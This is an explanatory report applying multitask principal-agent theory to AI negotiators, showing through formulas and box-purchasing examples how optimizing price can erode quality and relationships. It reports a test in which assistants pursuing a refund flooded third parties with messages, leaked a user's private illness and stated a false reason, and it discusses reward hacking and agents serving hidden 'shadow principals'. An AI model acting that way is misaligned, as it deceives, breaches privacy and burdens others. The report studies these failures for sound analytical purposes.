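# Multitask incentive theory and AI negotiators that optimize only measurable deal terms

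## What an AI negotiator is asked to do, and which parts of a deal are measured

An AI negotiator is software that bargains over a deal for a person or an organisation. For example, a food company buys two million cardboard boxes a year at 50 cents each, and its contract is about to run out. It gives an AI system access to its email, last year's contract and a list of rival suppliers, and asks for a renewal on better terms. The system writes to the current supplier, collects two rival quotes, trades offers for a few days and returns a draft contract at 47 cents. The company can see at once that it will save $60,000 a year, but it will need much longer to find out whether the boxes hold up in a damp warehouse or whether the supplier will still find extra stock for it before Christmas.

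In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that strong rewards for measurable work can draw an agent away from work that nobody can measure. This report examines whether pushing an AI negotiator to optimize price similarly harms quality, the other terms, the relationship between the parties and the interests of outsiders.

### The five parts of a deal

The parts of the packaging contract become known at different times, and that timing largely determines which of them can be scored on the day of signing.

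| Part of the deal | In the packaging contract | When it becomes known | Can it enter a score at signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Cents per box, volume discounts | At signing | Yes |
| Quality | Strength of the board, print, share of faulty boxes | On delivery and in use, over weeks or months | Only through a specification, a sample or the supplier's past record |
| Other terms | Payment dates, warranty, delivery windows | The wording at signing, the full worth only when a payment falls due or something goes wrong | Yes, if someone first decides what each term is worth |
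| Relationship | Early warning of problems, priority in a shortage, goodwill at the next renewal | Over years, often only in a crisis | No |
| Effects on third parties | Working hours at the box plant, pollution from the paper mill | Late, and often never to the buyer | Rarely, through certificates or estimates |

A term such as the payment date can go unscored simply because nobody has calculated its value. If the food company borrows at 8% a year, paying after 60 days instead of 30 is worth about 0.3 cents on a 47-cent box. A delegate given this figure can trade payment dates against price, but otherwise it has no reason to ask for the later date. A warranty is harder to value because, although the contract states its length, its worth depends on how often boxes fail and how readily the supplier pays claims.

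Quality is hard to judge mostly because the results arrive late. The company will have a fair idea of the share of crushed boxes by the summer, which is too late to judge a negotiation that ended in January but in time to judge the next one. The company may never be able to measure the relationship cleanly, because its value depends partly on what the supplier would do in a shortage, which the company can't observe in a year without one.

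Effects on outsiders also differ because the company may not care about them. It may care about working hours at the box plant but have no measure of them. If it doesn't care, even a score that perfectly measured everything the company values would leave those hours out.

### The parties, the money and the stand-in

The food company is the principal, the person or organisation for whom a negotiator acts. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economic study of markets with AI agents, uses the word for anyone who deploys such an agent, whether a consumer, a firm or a platform. The standard American legal definition of agency, cited in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), also requires the agent to consent to act for the principal and remain subject to its control. Whether software can consent is a legal question, and the economic sense is enough here.

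An AI delegate is the system that negotiates or transacts for the principal. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, here the box supplier, and it may have its own AI delegate. A third party is someone who is affected by the deal but does not take part in the negotiation.

Each side has a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still accept the deal. Suppose the food company's best alternative is to buy the same box from a rival for 56 cents, and its current supplier would rather lose the contract than sell below 44. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The 12-cent difference is the surplus, the total gain from dealing, though "surplus" can also mean one party's share of that gain. At 47 cents, the buyer's share is 9 cents a box and the supplier's is 3.

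These figures are for one particular box. Suppose the supplier can also offer a box of lighter board that costs 2 cents less to make but gets crushed more often, which costs the buyer an average of 5 cents a box in damaged goods. The supplier can cut its price to 45 cents and still earn its 3 cents. On a score that records only price, the buyer gains another 2 cents a box, or $40,000 a year. When the damaged goods are counted, the buyer's share falls from 9 cents a box to 6, leaving it $60,000 a year worse off than with the sturdier box at 47 cents.

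Price was a proxy here, a measurable stand-in for what the principal values. It works well as long as the box stays the same, but fails once the delegate can get a lower price by accepting a different box. A measured term is any part of the deal that enters the delegate's instructions, reward or evaluation as a number. An unmeasured term is a part the principal values but no score includes.

### Observing a term and scoring it

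A principal can observe many things that it cannot put into a score. The purchasing manager at the food company knows which supplier answers the phone on a Friday afternoon and which one uses the contract as an excuse not to help. To score this, she would have to define it in advance, quantify it, decide how many cents it is worth, and make sure a clever negotiator could not satisfy the definition on paper alone. Contract theorists similarly distinguish between what the parties can see and what they could prove in court. The standard is often stricter for an AI delegate, because an automatic score has to be calculated, whereas a judge can hear witnesses.

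*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, lists properties of tasks that include verifiability, the difficulty and cost of checking the result, and subjectivity, the extent to which success is a matter of preference. It says an objective task can run on a strict pass-or-fail contract, while a highly subjective one typically needs a person to keep supplying the values during the work. A negotiation has both objective and subjective parts. Anyone can check the price per box, but two managers in the same company might disagree about whether a company is "a supplier we can work with".

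An AI negotiator is also limited by how well its principal can describe what it wants. Shahidi and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may miss what its principal wants. The principal may be unable to state its preferences fully, or the agent may misread what the principal did state. They expect better models to reduce the misreading, but the problem of preferences that the principal can't put into words may persist. In their example of a house sale, the seller's agent needs to know little more than how the seller weighs price against speed, but the buyer's agent has to know about light, parks, the number of bedrooms and much else. Similarly, in the packaging contract, the supplier mainly wants a good price, a steady volume and prompt payment, all of which it can write down, so the unmeasured terms are mostly on the buyer's side.

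A delegate may still consider terms that nobody scored. Shahidi and colleagues also point out that language models fill gaps in their instructions with reasonable assumptions. In one study they describe, crowdworkers wrote down which online tasks they like, and a model then picked tasks for them. If a worker refuses to record audio, such a model can infer that the worker also dislikes recording video. A delegate might similarly infer that a food company does not want boxes that collapse. A major question for the evidence is how far this inference holds up under strong pressure on price.

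### How pressure on price reaches a delegate

The pressure to optimize measurable terms can come from the principal's written instructions, the training reward, the benchmark a developer uses to judge its models, and buyers who choose among products by their reported savings.

Instructions are the most obvious of these. A manager can write "get below 47 cents" in a few seconds but would need pages to describe a good supplier, so the instruction gives the price and omits the rest. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) illustrates what may happen when an AI is given only a monetary goal. The testing company asked six AI assistants to recover a £350 train fare after the 28-day claim window had closed. The assistants could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered all their messages. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, including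 50 to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about a mother's illness, which was private, and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. Such behaviour would burden other people and compromise the user's privacy, but a measure of pounds recovered would miss both harms. The assistants were not choosing among goods, though, so the test could not show whether they would sacrifice quality for a lower price.

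The training reward shapes the model's behaviour earlier, where the principal can't see it. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score for a practice negotiation is the discount, the model learns whatever brings discounts, and it may keep doing it in deals where the instructions never mention price. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish two faults. In reward misspecification, the designers give the system an incomplete objective, such as one that leaves out quality. In reward hacking, the system scores well by exploiting a loophole, against the designers' intent. The lighter cardboard could be either, depending on whether the designers forgot about quality or thought a written specification had covered it.

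This reward differs from a wage. Shahidi and colleagues note that AI agents get no utility from money, although developers can program them to pursue it, and Kolt doubts that the usual ways of designing incentives will work on AI agents. It is therefore an open question whether results about paid workers can apply to such a system.

A company that tracks its models by a benchmark score tends to fix what lowers the score and release the version that scores highest. OpenAI's *LifeVal*, which appeared in November 2026, is a benchmark for everyday tasks. According to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), it has 169 equally weighted tasks, and OpenAI had used it for a year to track its models and decide what to improve. The average score rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra. One task is to buy groceries within a budget,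 according to 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, in the Chinese outlet DoNews.

LifeVal's tasks involve more than price. One is choosing a kindergarten, where a good answer has to weigh location and the family's needs as well as cost. OpenAI has not published the full task list or the scoring method, so an outsider cannot tell whether the grocery score depends at all on fresh vegetables or only on staying under the limit. That difference matters a lot to a developer who trains toward the score.

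The way buyers compare products also favors measurable terms. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to pick agents by benchmarks and word of mouth, and a sum of money saved suits both. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a December 2026 announcement about its personal assistants, the first two of five household examples are a better deal on an internet bill and a refund request for a television that has become $300 cheaper. Both services are useful, and they are also easier to advertise than a good relationship preserved with a supplier. A reported saving depends on a baseline, which may be last year's price, the list price or the counterparty's opening offer, so a seller of AI delegates has some freedom to choose a flattering one. If customers reward the largest figure, products that maximize it gain market share even when no developer meant to neglect quality.

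The principal can quickly rewrite its instructions, but it usually has no say over the reward or the benchmark, and a single customer has little influence over commercial pressures. Those pressures do not always favour a low price. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent Muse helps to complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Such a fee would give Meta an interest in closing the deal and, if the fee rises with the amount spent, in a higher price.

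### Purchasing agents in use

Consumer agents with access to a payment card became widely available in the second half of 2026. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September and says users can have it "negotiate on their behalf" (Ortutay 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Muse can also book travel and pay with the user's card, but a separate control system makes it ask the user before doing anything consequential, according to Constantin (2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). By 21 October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Fewer used it regularly. Internal figures from some weeks after the launch show that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week (The Information, *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*).

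OpenAI's counterpart, Dots, started in September for subscribers at $100 a month. On 2 December the company opened it to $20 subscribers and extended it to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can make purchases through any account the user connects. American subscribers at the $20 level also gained Wallet, a feature that completes a purchase inside ChatGPT once the user approves it (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). When approving a purchase, the user can check the item and the price but has little way to check how well the item will last.

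AI agents still rarely buy things themselves. On Black Friday 2026, more than half of shoppers used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150 (Manic, 2026, *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*). Reluctance may explain part of the gap, as *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that most consumers do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. These figures count accounts, prompts and orders, and do not separate prices that an agent negotiated from prices it accepted at the checkout. The agents that companies use in procurement are more similar to the packaging delegate than these shopping agents are.

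## The Holmström–Milgrom model of an agent with several tasks

Until about 1990, the agent in most economic models of incentives had a single task. The employer paid for a result that depended on both effort and luck, and economists worked out how closely pay should follow the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Pay then affects which work the agent does as well as how hard she works. The multitask problem is the distortion that arises when the employer can reward only some of the tasks.

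Holmström and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. The critics thought a fixed salary would do less damage. A model with one task cannot represent their concern because it has no other task for the teacher to neglect.

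A human purchasing manager negotiating the packaging contract would face the same problem. She can spend an hour getting the price down or checking that the board will hold up in a damp warehouse, but the figures at signing will reflect only the work on price.

### Effort, pay and risk

The manager chooses two amounts of effort, t1 on price and t2 on quality. They cost her C(t1,t2) in time and trouble, and they bring the company an expected benefit of B(t1,t2). The company cannot see the efforts themselves. It sees two signals:

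x1 = t1 + ε1 and x2 = t2 + ε2

The terms ε1 and ε2 are random errors that average zero. For example, a fall in the price of wood pulp can make a lazy negotiator look good. The variances of these errors, σ1² and σ2², describe how noisy each signal is. A signal is exact if its variance is zero and worthless if its variance is infinite.

The company pays a wage that rises in a straight line with the signals:

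w = s + b1·x1 + b2·x2

Here s is a fixed salary, and b1 and b2 are the incentive strengths, each the extra pay for one more unit of the corresponding performance measure. If x1 counts dollars saved and b1 is 0.3, the manager is paid 30 cents for every dollar saved.

She dislikes risk, and the coefficient r says how much. With the particular utility function in the model, and independent errors that follow a normal distribution, her uncertain income is worth as much to her as this certain sum:

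s + b1·t1 + b2·t2 − C(t1,t2) − ½r(b1²σ1² + b2²σ2²)

The last term is the manager's risk premium. It grows with the square of the incentive, so doubling b1 quadruples it.

The company has no such aversion and simply expects to earn B(t1,t2) minus the wage. When the two sides' payoffs are added together, the wage cancels out and leaves the total surplus:

B(t1,t2) − C(t1,t2) − ½r(b1²σ1² + b2²σ2²)

The best contract maximizes this total, and the salary s then divides it between the company and the manager. The company has to consider her effort and risk even if it does not care about her comfort, because the salary has to make the job worth taking.

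The linear wage needs some defence, since many employers instead pay a bonus for reaching a target. Such bonuses encourage people to manipulate the timing of results. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, recounts that division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose on the previous year. They produced steady growth by shifting shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm. Under a linear wage, each additional dollar saved earns the same reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a linear wage is the best contract when the agent works continuously, sees her results accumulate and can adjust as she goes, though the proof needs strong assumptions about risk and noise.

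### The best incentive when nobody can measure quality

With price as the only task, the manager raises her effort until another unit costs her as much as it earns. In symbols, b1 = C1, where C1 is the marginal cost of effort on price. Subscripts on B and C mark derivatives from here on, so B1 is the value to the company of one more unit of t1, and C11 is the rate at which C1 climbs as t1 increases. The best incentive for a single task is then

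b1 = B1 / (1 + r·σ1²·C11)

If the manager doesn't mind risk, or the measure is exact, b1 equals B1 and she receives the full value of what she adds. Otherwise the company accepts less effort from her to reduce the risk she bears.

If the manager's job also includes quality, which nobody can measure at signing, then σ2² is infinite in the model. Any reward for x2 would expose her to unlimited risk, so the company sets b2 to zero. She still does some quality work because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount without extra pay. She stops where one more unit would begin to be a burden, which is where C2 = 0.

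A higher b1 moves both efforts. As t1 rises, the manager has to change t2 to keep C2 at zero:

dt2/dt1 = −C12/C22

C12 measures how much an extra unit of work on price raises the marginal cost of work on quality, and C22 is how quickly the marginal cost of quality work rises by itself. If the ratio is 0.5, every extra hour on price removes half an hour from quality. Once she has made that adjustment, her response to the incentive is

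dt1/db1 = 1 / (C11 − C12²/C22)

The company can now weigh a small increase in b1. Each extra unit of t1 is worth B1 to the company and costs the manager b1 in effort. It also removes C12/C22 units of quality work, each worth B2, and the manager saves nothing by dropping them because their marginal cost to her was zero. Finally, the stronger incentive adds r·σ1²·b1 to the risk premium. At the best b1 the gains and losses balance:

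(B1 − b1 − B2·C12/C22) / (C11 − C12²/C22) = r·σ1²·b1

Solving for b1 gives the central formula of the model:

**b1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / (1 + r·σ1²·(C11 − C12²/C22))**

The numerator is the value of one more unit of effort on price, minus the value of the quality work it displaces. The denominator accounts for risk and is large when the manager fears risk, when the savings figure is noisy, or when she responds so little to pay that the company needs a large b1 to change her effort. The best contract satisfies this formula, but the formula does not give b1 directly, because B1 and B2 can change with the amount of effort.

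The size of the effect can be calculated for an example cost function, C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1·t2 − 3(t1 + t2), where the last term represents the manager's enjoyment of her work. With no incentives, she spends 2 hours a day on price and 2 on quality. C11 and C22 are both 1 and C12 is 0.5, so a b1 of 0.75 raises her time on price to 3 hours and cuts her time on quality to 1.5. If another hour on price is always worth 1 to the company, the best incentive depends on the value of quality as follows.

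| Value of another hour on quality (B2) | Best b1 with an exact measure of savings (r·σ1² = 0) | Best b1 with a noisy one (r·σ1² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.29 |

When an hour on quality is worth as much as an hour on price, the company should halve the incentive even though it measures savings perfectly. Deliberately weakening a measured incentive to protect unmeasured work is called muting. Noise shrinks the best b1 but does not change its sign, so a better measure of savings would not make b1 positive in the lower two rows.

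In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) explains why the company gains from muting the incentive at least a little whenever the two kinds of work draw on the same time and attention. Suppose the company starts by paying the manager the full value of her savings. The last hour she spends on price is then worth almost exactly the effort it takes, so losing it does almost no harm. Moving that hour to quality does real good, because she was spending too little time on quality before.

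The incentive should be zero when B1 = B2·C12/C22, and negative when B1 is smaller than that. Under a negative incentive, the manager's pay falls as her savings grow, so she could easily exploit the contract by paying the supplier's list price without asking for a discount. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that if an agent can always reduce measured performance without any loss to herself, the lowest practical incentive is zero. The company may then do best to pay nothing for savings that it both values and measures exactly.

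C12 is negative if work on price makes work on quality easier, for example because visiting a box plant helps the manager both to bargain and to spot weak board. The formula then gives a stronger incentive on price than the one-task model would. With C12 at −0.5 and both values at 1, b1 rises to 1.5 under an exact measure. This increase depends on how the tasks interact in the manager's costs. It does not arise merely because the company gets more from a low price when quality is also high, since the formula does not include the interaction between tasks in B.

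### The case for a fixed wage

In much of the 1991 paper, the agent's cost depends only on her total attention, t1 + t2, so an hour on price tires her exactly as much as an hour on quality. If price pays even slightly more, she has no reason to spend time on quality, so she will work on both only if b1 = b2. When quality is measured poorly, the company has to keep both incentives equally weak. If quality can't be measured at all, b2 is zero and b1 has to be zero too.

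Holmström and Milgrom prove a version of this for a contractor who remodels a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The proof assumes that the unmeasured work is essential, so the job is worth nothing to the owner if the contractor completely ignores that work. It also assumes that the contractor will do a total amount of work, t̄, without any incentive. Work up to t̄ is no burden to him, but he wants to be paid for any work beyond it.

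The owner has three options:

- With no bonus for speed, the contractor works t̄ hours. He doesn't mind how he divides them, so he divides them as the owner asks, and the job has a positive value.
- With any positive bonus, however small, he puts all his attention into speed. The essential work disappears and the job becomes worthless, although he may work longer hours than before.
- With a penalty for speed, he neglects the deadline altogether. The owner loses the value of punctuality, and the contractor still bears the risk of uncertain pay.

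A fixed wage is therefore the best linear contract, even when the contractor is not averse to risk (r = 0).

The fixed-wage result relies on the contractor's willingness to work for no extra pay. If t̄, the effort he supplies without incentive pay, were zero, a fixed wage would still be the best linear contract, but he would collect the money and do nothing, and the owner would be better off not hiring him. The result also relies on his indifference between tasks, which lets the owner decide the split by instruction. A contractor who preferred plastering to paperwork would need more than instructions to divide his effort as the owner wanted.

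The collapse at the smallest bonus comes from the assumption that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes. In the earlier numerical example, the manager moves away from quality gradually, and a moderate incentive is often right. The model therefore supports a fixed wage in a fairly extreme case and weaker incentives in a much wider range of cases.

Holmstrom and Milgrom support the model with some everyday observations. Home-remodelling contracts seldom reward timely completion, although delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do. They attribute the difference to commercial work being more standardized, so buyers can specify and check its quality. They also mention a competing explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would cause any completion clause to lapse. Piece rates are fairly rare in manufacturing, and factories that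 use them often inspect quality carefully. These patterns fit the theory, but they come from comparing different kinds of work, so they can't show what would happen if one employer strengthened one incentive.

Muting incentives is one of several remedies in the paper. An employer can also divide work so that one person does all the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones, but this fails where tasks are inseparable, as speed and care are for a worker making a single part. It can restrict outside activities, for example by forbidding a salesperson to sell other firms' products. Such limits are most useful where performance is hard to measure and pay is therefore flat. It can also transfer ownership of an asset to the agent, who then bears the long-run consequences of neglecting it. Fast-food franchisees, who own their businesses, kept at least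 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit.

### Baker's model: a measure that rewards the wrong actions

So far the manager has neglected quality because price took up her time. The Harvard economist George Baker studied a different problem in papers from 1992 and 2002. A measure can reward actions that are useless or harmful to the principal, even if the agent has plenty of time and the measure contains no error.

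In the 1992 model, the agent learns something about the situation before acting, and the principal can't tell one situation from another. A purchasing manager might know that one supplier can cut its price because it has bought a faster machine, while another can do so only by using thinner board. The two discounts look the same in her figures. If the thinner board brings the larger discount, she will put more work into the worse deal. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this is mathematically a multitask problem, since bargaining with each supplier can count as a separate task.

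Holmström gives the American bank Wells Fargo as an example. Its branch managers had strong incentives to sell more products to existing customers, and as the targets tightened, some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These accounts counted as sales but earned the bank only about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the damage to its reputation cost it far more. Counting the accounts more accurately would not have helped, because they really existed.

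The same thing can happen in purchasing. Suppose a manager can lower the price either by searching for cheaper suppliers or by squeezing the current one. Searching is worth +1 to the company per unit of effort. Squeezing is worth −0.5 because the supplier recovers the money through lighter board and slower help, which cost the company more than it saves. A unit of either effort lowers the price by the same amount. The company measures the price exactly, and the manager is risk-neutral.

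Her effort costs ½t1² + ½t2², where t1 is now searching and t2 is squeezing. The marginal cost of each equals the amount she is already doing, and each unit earns her b. She therefore chooses t1 = b and t2 = b. Searching adds b to the company's value, squeezing removes 0.5b, and the total cost of effort is b². The net value is

0.5b − b²

| Incentive strength b | Fall in the price | Value of searching | Loss from squeezing | Cost of effort | Net value |
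|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

Net value peaks at b = 0.25, returns to zero at b = 0.5 and falls to −0.5 at b = 1, while the price keeps falling as b rises. A company that judged the manager by price alone would consider b = 1 four times as successful as b = 0.25. It would also have a reasonable argument for choosing b = 1, which would be the best incentive if each unit of price reduction were really worth 1.

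Even at its best, the price incentive creates little net value. A manager who searched until more effort was no longer worth it, and never squeezed, would create a net value of 0.5, eight times as much. The company can't reach 0.5 by adjusting b, because a higher b increases both searching and squeezing.

The losses at high b depend on the cost of effort. Before subtracting that cost, the company's gain is 0.5b, which keeps rising with b. With the same numbers, a company using software whose effort costs almost nothing would have no reason to weaken the incentive. But if squeezing did more harm than searching did good, say at −1.5 per unit of squeezing, the company would lose value at any positive b, whatever the cost of effort.

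### Alignment and noise

Gibbons gives the general solution for this kind of problem. Let f1 and f2 be the values of the two actions to the principal, and g1 and g2 their effects on the measure. With the same quadratic cost of effort and no aversion to risk, the best incentive is

b = (f1·g1 + f2·g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (|f| / |g|)·cos θ

In the purchasing example, f is (1, −0.5) and g is (1, 1), which gives 0.5/2, or 0.25. Drawn as arrows, f and g have lengths |f| and |g|, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths corrects for scale, since a measure that responds strongly to effort needs only a small reward per unit. The cosine describes alignment. It is 1 when the measure rewards the actions in the proportions that the principal values, and 0 when rewarding the measure does no good. The angle in the example is about 72 degrees. If squeezing were worth −1, the angle would be 90 degrees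 and the best incentive would be zero.

Gibbons points out that the tasks do not compete for the manager's attention in this cost function. Squeezing does not make searching more tiring, so C12 is zero. Baker's distortion can therefore arise without the mechanism behind the 1991 formula, although both can operate in the same job.

Gibbons credits Baker with showing that a good measure is one that leads to valuable actions when it is rewarded, and not, as is commonly assumed, the one that correlates most closely with what the principal wants. For example, a division's earnings and its parent company's share price may move together simply because both follow the business cycle. A manager rewarded for earnings would still neglect long-term investment.

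In the purchasing example, a noisy measure can be better than an exact one if it is better aligned. Suppose an experienced colleague assesses the manager's work, adding 1 for each unit of searching and deducting 0.5 for each unit of squeezing, but with random errors. The manager now has no reason to squeeze. If she dislikes risk enough that r·σ² = 1, the best incentive on this assessment is 0.5 and the net value is 0.25, four times the maximum under the exact price measure. The assessment remains the better measure until r·σ² reaches 7.

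Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics and the Trade-Off*, qualifies this ranking. He compares measures that are equally responsive to effort relative to their noise. The perfectly aligned measure is reliably the best only if all tasks are equally difficult for the agent and effort on one does not change the difficulty of another. Otherwise his formula favours a measure that puts extra weight on the easier tasks, because the same exposure to risk induces more effort on them. So a company with a cautious manager might reasonably give a valuable but exhausting task less weight than its value alone would suggest. When r is zero, the aligned measure is best regardless of the tasks' difficulty.

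## Whether the result holds for an agent without wages, effort costs or fear of risk

The purchasing manager in the Holmström–Milgrom model works for a wage, gets tired and dislikes an uncertain income. None of this obviously applies to an AI delegate. Whether the AI would still neglect quality depends on which of the model's assumptions cause the manager's neglect, and on whether something else can have the same effect.

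### What stands in for each assumption

| In the human model | Closest counterpart in an AI delegate | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| A wage that rises with measured savings | The training reward, or the goal in the instructions | Shapes behavior, but compensates nobody |
| A personal cost of effort | A limit on computation, messages or time | Real, but the principal can buy more |
| Dislike of risk | Usually none | Poor, unless training happens to produce it |
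| Effort the employer can't see | Model weights, hidden reasoning, material only the delegate has read | Good |
| Tasks that compete for attention | Tasks that compete for computation, and terms that compete within the deal | Good for the terms, weaker for computation |
| Some work without extra pay | Concern for unstated wishes, learned in earlier training | Plausible, but of unknown strength |
| A single employer | The user, perhaps alongside a developer or platform | Often poor |

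A wage compensates the manager for her effort and risk, but a training reward does not compensate a model for either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) nevertheless find a similar conflict in both cases in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A human agent has her own interests, whereas a designer sets an AI system's goal and could in principle make it match the principal's. The conflict begins when the written reward differs from what the principal values. The system acts on the written reward, so an AI negotiator can work against the buyer without being selfish.

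Most people also dislike work, whereas an AI agent need not. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that a designer can in principle write an agent's reward so that it has no reason to shirk. The agent's computation is still finite, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) rebuilds the 1991 model around that limit. In the rebuilt model, the agent divides a fixed amount of computation among several dimensions of quality, so computation used to compare quotes is not available for reading test reports on the board.

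Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, treat a prompt as a reward that can refer only to coarse features of the output, and the computation a model uses on a task as its budget. They prove that a larger budget increases the amount of output but does not widen the range of proportions in the output that a reward can bring about. In their model, a principal who can't get the right balance of price and quality from a prompt can't get it by giving the AI more computation.

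The result depends less on fear of risk. An agent that maximizes its expected reward has r = 0, but the formula for the best incentive still subtracts the value of lost quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom write that risk aversion is not essential to their analysis, because the problem remains whenever the employer observes its own benefit too poorly to pass it on to the agent. Language models also may not be neutral toward risk. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which the models' choices fit textbook theories of preference, including preferences about risk, and later researchers who dispute whether those preferences are stable.

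The delegate's actions can be as hard to observe as the manager's. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three obstacles to observing an agent: material that only the agent has in its context window, model weights that are hard to interpret, and reasoning that the agent reveals selectively or not at all. However, a company can store every email its delegate sends, which gives it a fuller record than it has of a manager's phone calls.

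The assumption of a single employer may fail too. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests influence an agent that supposedly serves its user. This problem is separate from the multitask one, because an agent that steers its user toward an advertiser's boxes may neglect both price and quality.

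### A trade-off inside the deal

With unlimited time and energy, the manager could bargain hard over the price and still inspect every sample. But an AI delegate can face a trade-off within the deal itself, as with the lighter board, because even the most efficient supplier can cut the price further by lowering quality. More computation does not remove this option and may help the delegate find it sooner.

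Suppose each unit of quality, q, is worth 12 to the buyer, and that a box of quality q costs the seller q² in total. Competition holds the price down to that cost. The surplus, all of which goes to the buyer, is

12q − q²

Another unit of quality is worth 12 and adds 2q to the cost, so the surplus is largest when 2q = 12, or q = 6. The price is then 36, the box is worth 72, and the surplus is 36. A delegate that minimizes the price chooses the lowest quality the specification allows. If that minimum is q = 1, the price falls from 36 to 1, a discount of 97%, while the surplus falls from 36 to 11.

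A delegate that gives quality some value, but too little, chooses a level in between. If it counts quality at half its true value, it maximizes 6q − q² and chooses q = 3.

| Value the delegate puts on a unit of quality | Quality | Price | True surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (the floor) | 1 | 11 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 12 (the true value) | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| 18 | 9 | 81 | 27 |

The buyer loses as much when the delegate overvalues quality by half as when it undervalues it by half. In general, if the delegate values quality at w times its true value, it chooses q = 6w and the surplus falls by 36(1 − w)², as long as the floor doesn't bind. An error of 10% reduces the surplus by only 0.36, or 1%. A rough estimate of what quality is worth can therefore be much better than leaving quality out.

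This example involves no wages, effort costs or fear of risk. The delegate doesn't even need to know about quality, because the seller can choose the cheaper materials. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a related result by the economists Farrell and Shapiro, who showed that a price clause can be worse than no contract because it weakens the incentive to supply quality.

The example assumes that the price equals the seller's cost. If the seller earns a profit, some discounts will come out of that profit and leave the box unchanged, so the buyer clearly gains. A delegate that looks only at price will pursue those discounts as well as the harmful ones.

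A buyer facing a seller with market power could even gain from using a delegate that undervalues quality. Suppose a single seller knows how the delegate values the box and makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the delegate has the true values, the seller offers q = 6 at a price of 72 and keeps the whole surplus of 36. If the delegate values quality at half, the seller can charge at most 6q, so it does best by offering q = 3 at a price of 18. That box is worth 36 to the buyer, who gains 18 instead of nothing, though the total surplus falls to 27.

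This is a version of an old idea in bargaining theory, that a principal can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal. Hadfield and Koh note that AI makes this easier because principals can, in theory, choose an agent's preferences freely. They warn that if every principal does so, a race to the bottom could destroy surplus. The buyer's advantage would also disappear if the seller could bypass the delegate and talk to the manager.

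### What happens to the attributes a proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of the result that whatever goes unmeasured falls to its minimum. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that covers only J of them, with J < L. The person wants more of every attribute, but increasing any of them uses up limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot improves the proxy as far as the resource limit allows, and the proxy is its only connection to the person's wishes.

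They prove in their first theorem that if this process settles, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, so the process could not have settled. In the box example, the attributes are quality and the money the buyer keeps, the limit is that the price must cover the seller's cost, and the proxy counts only the money.

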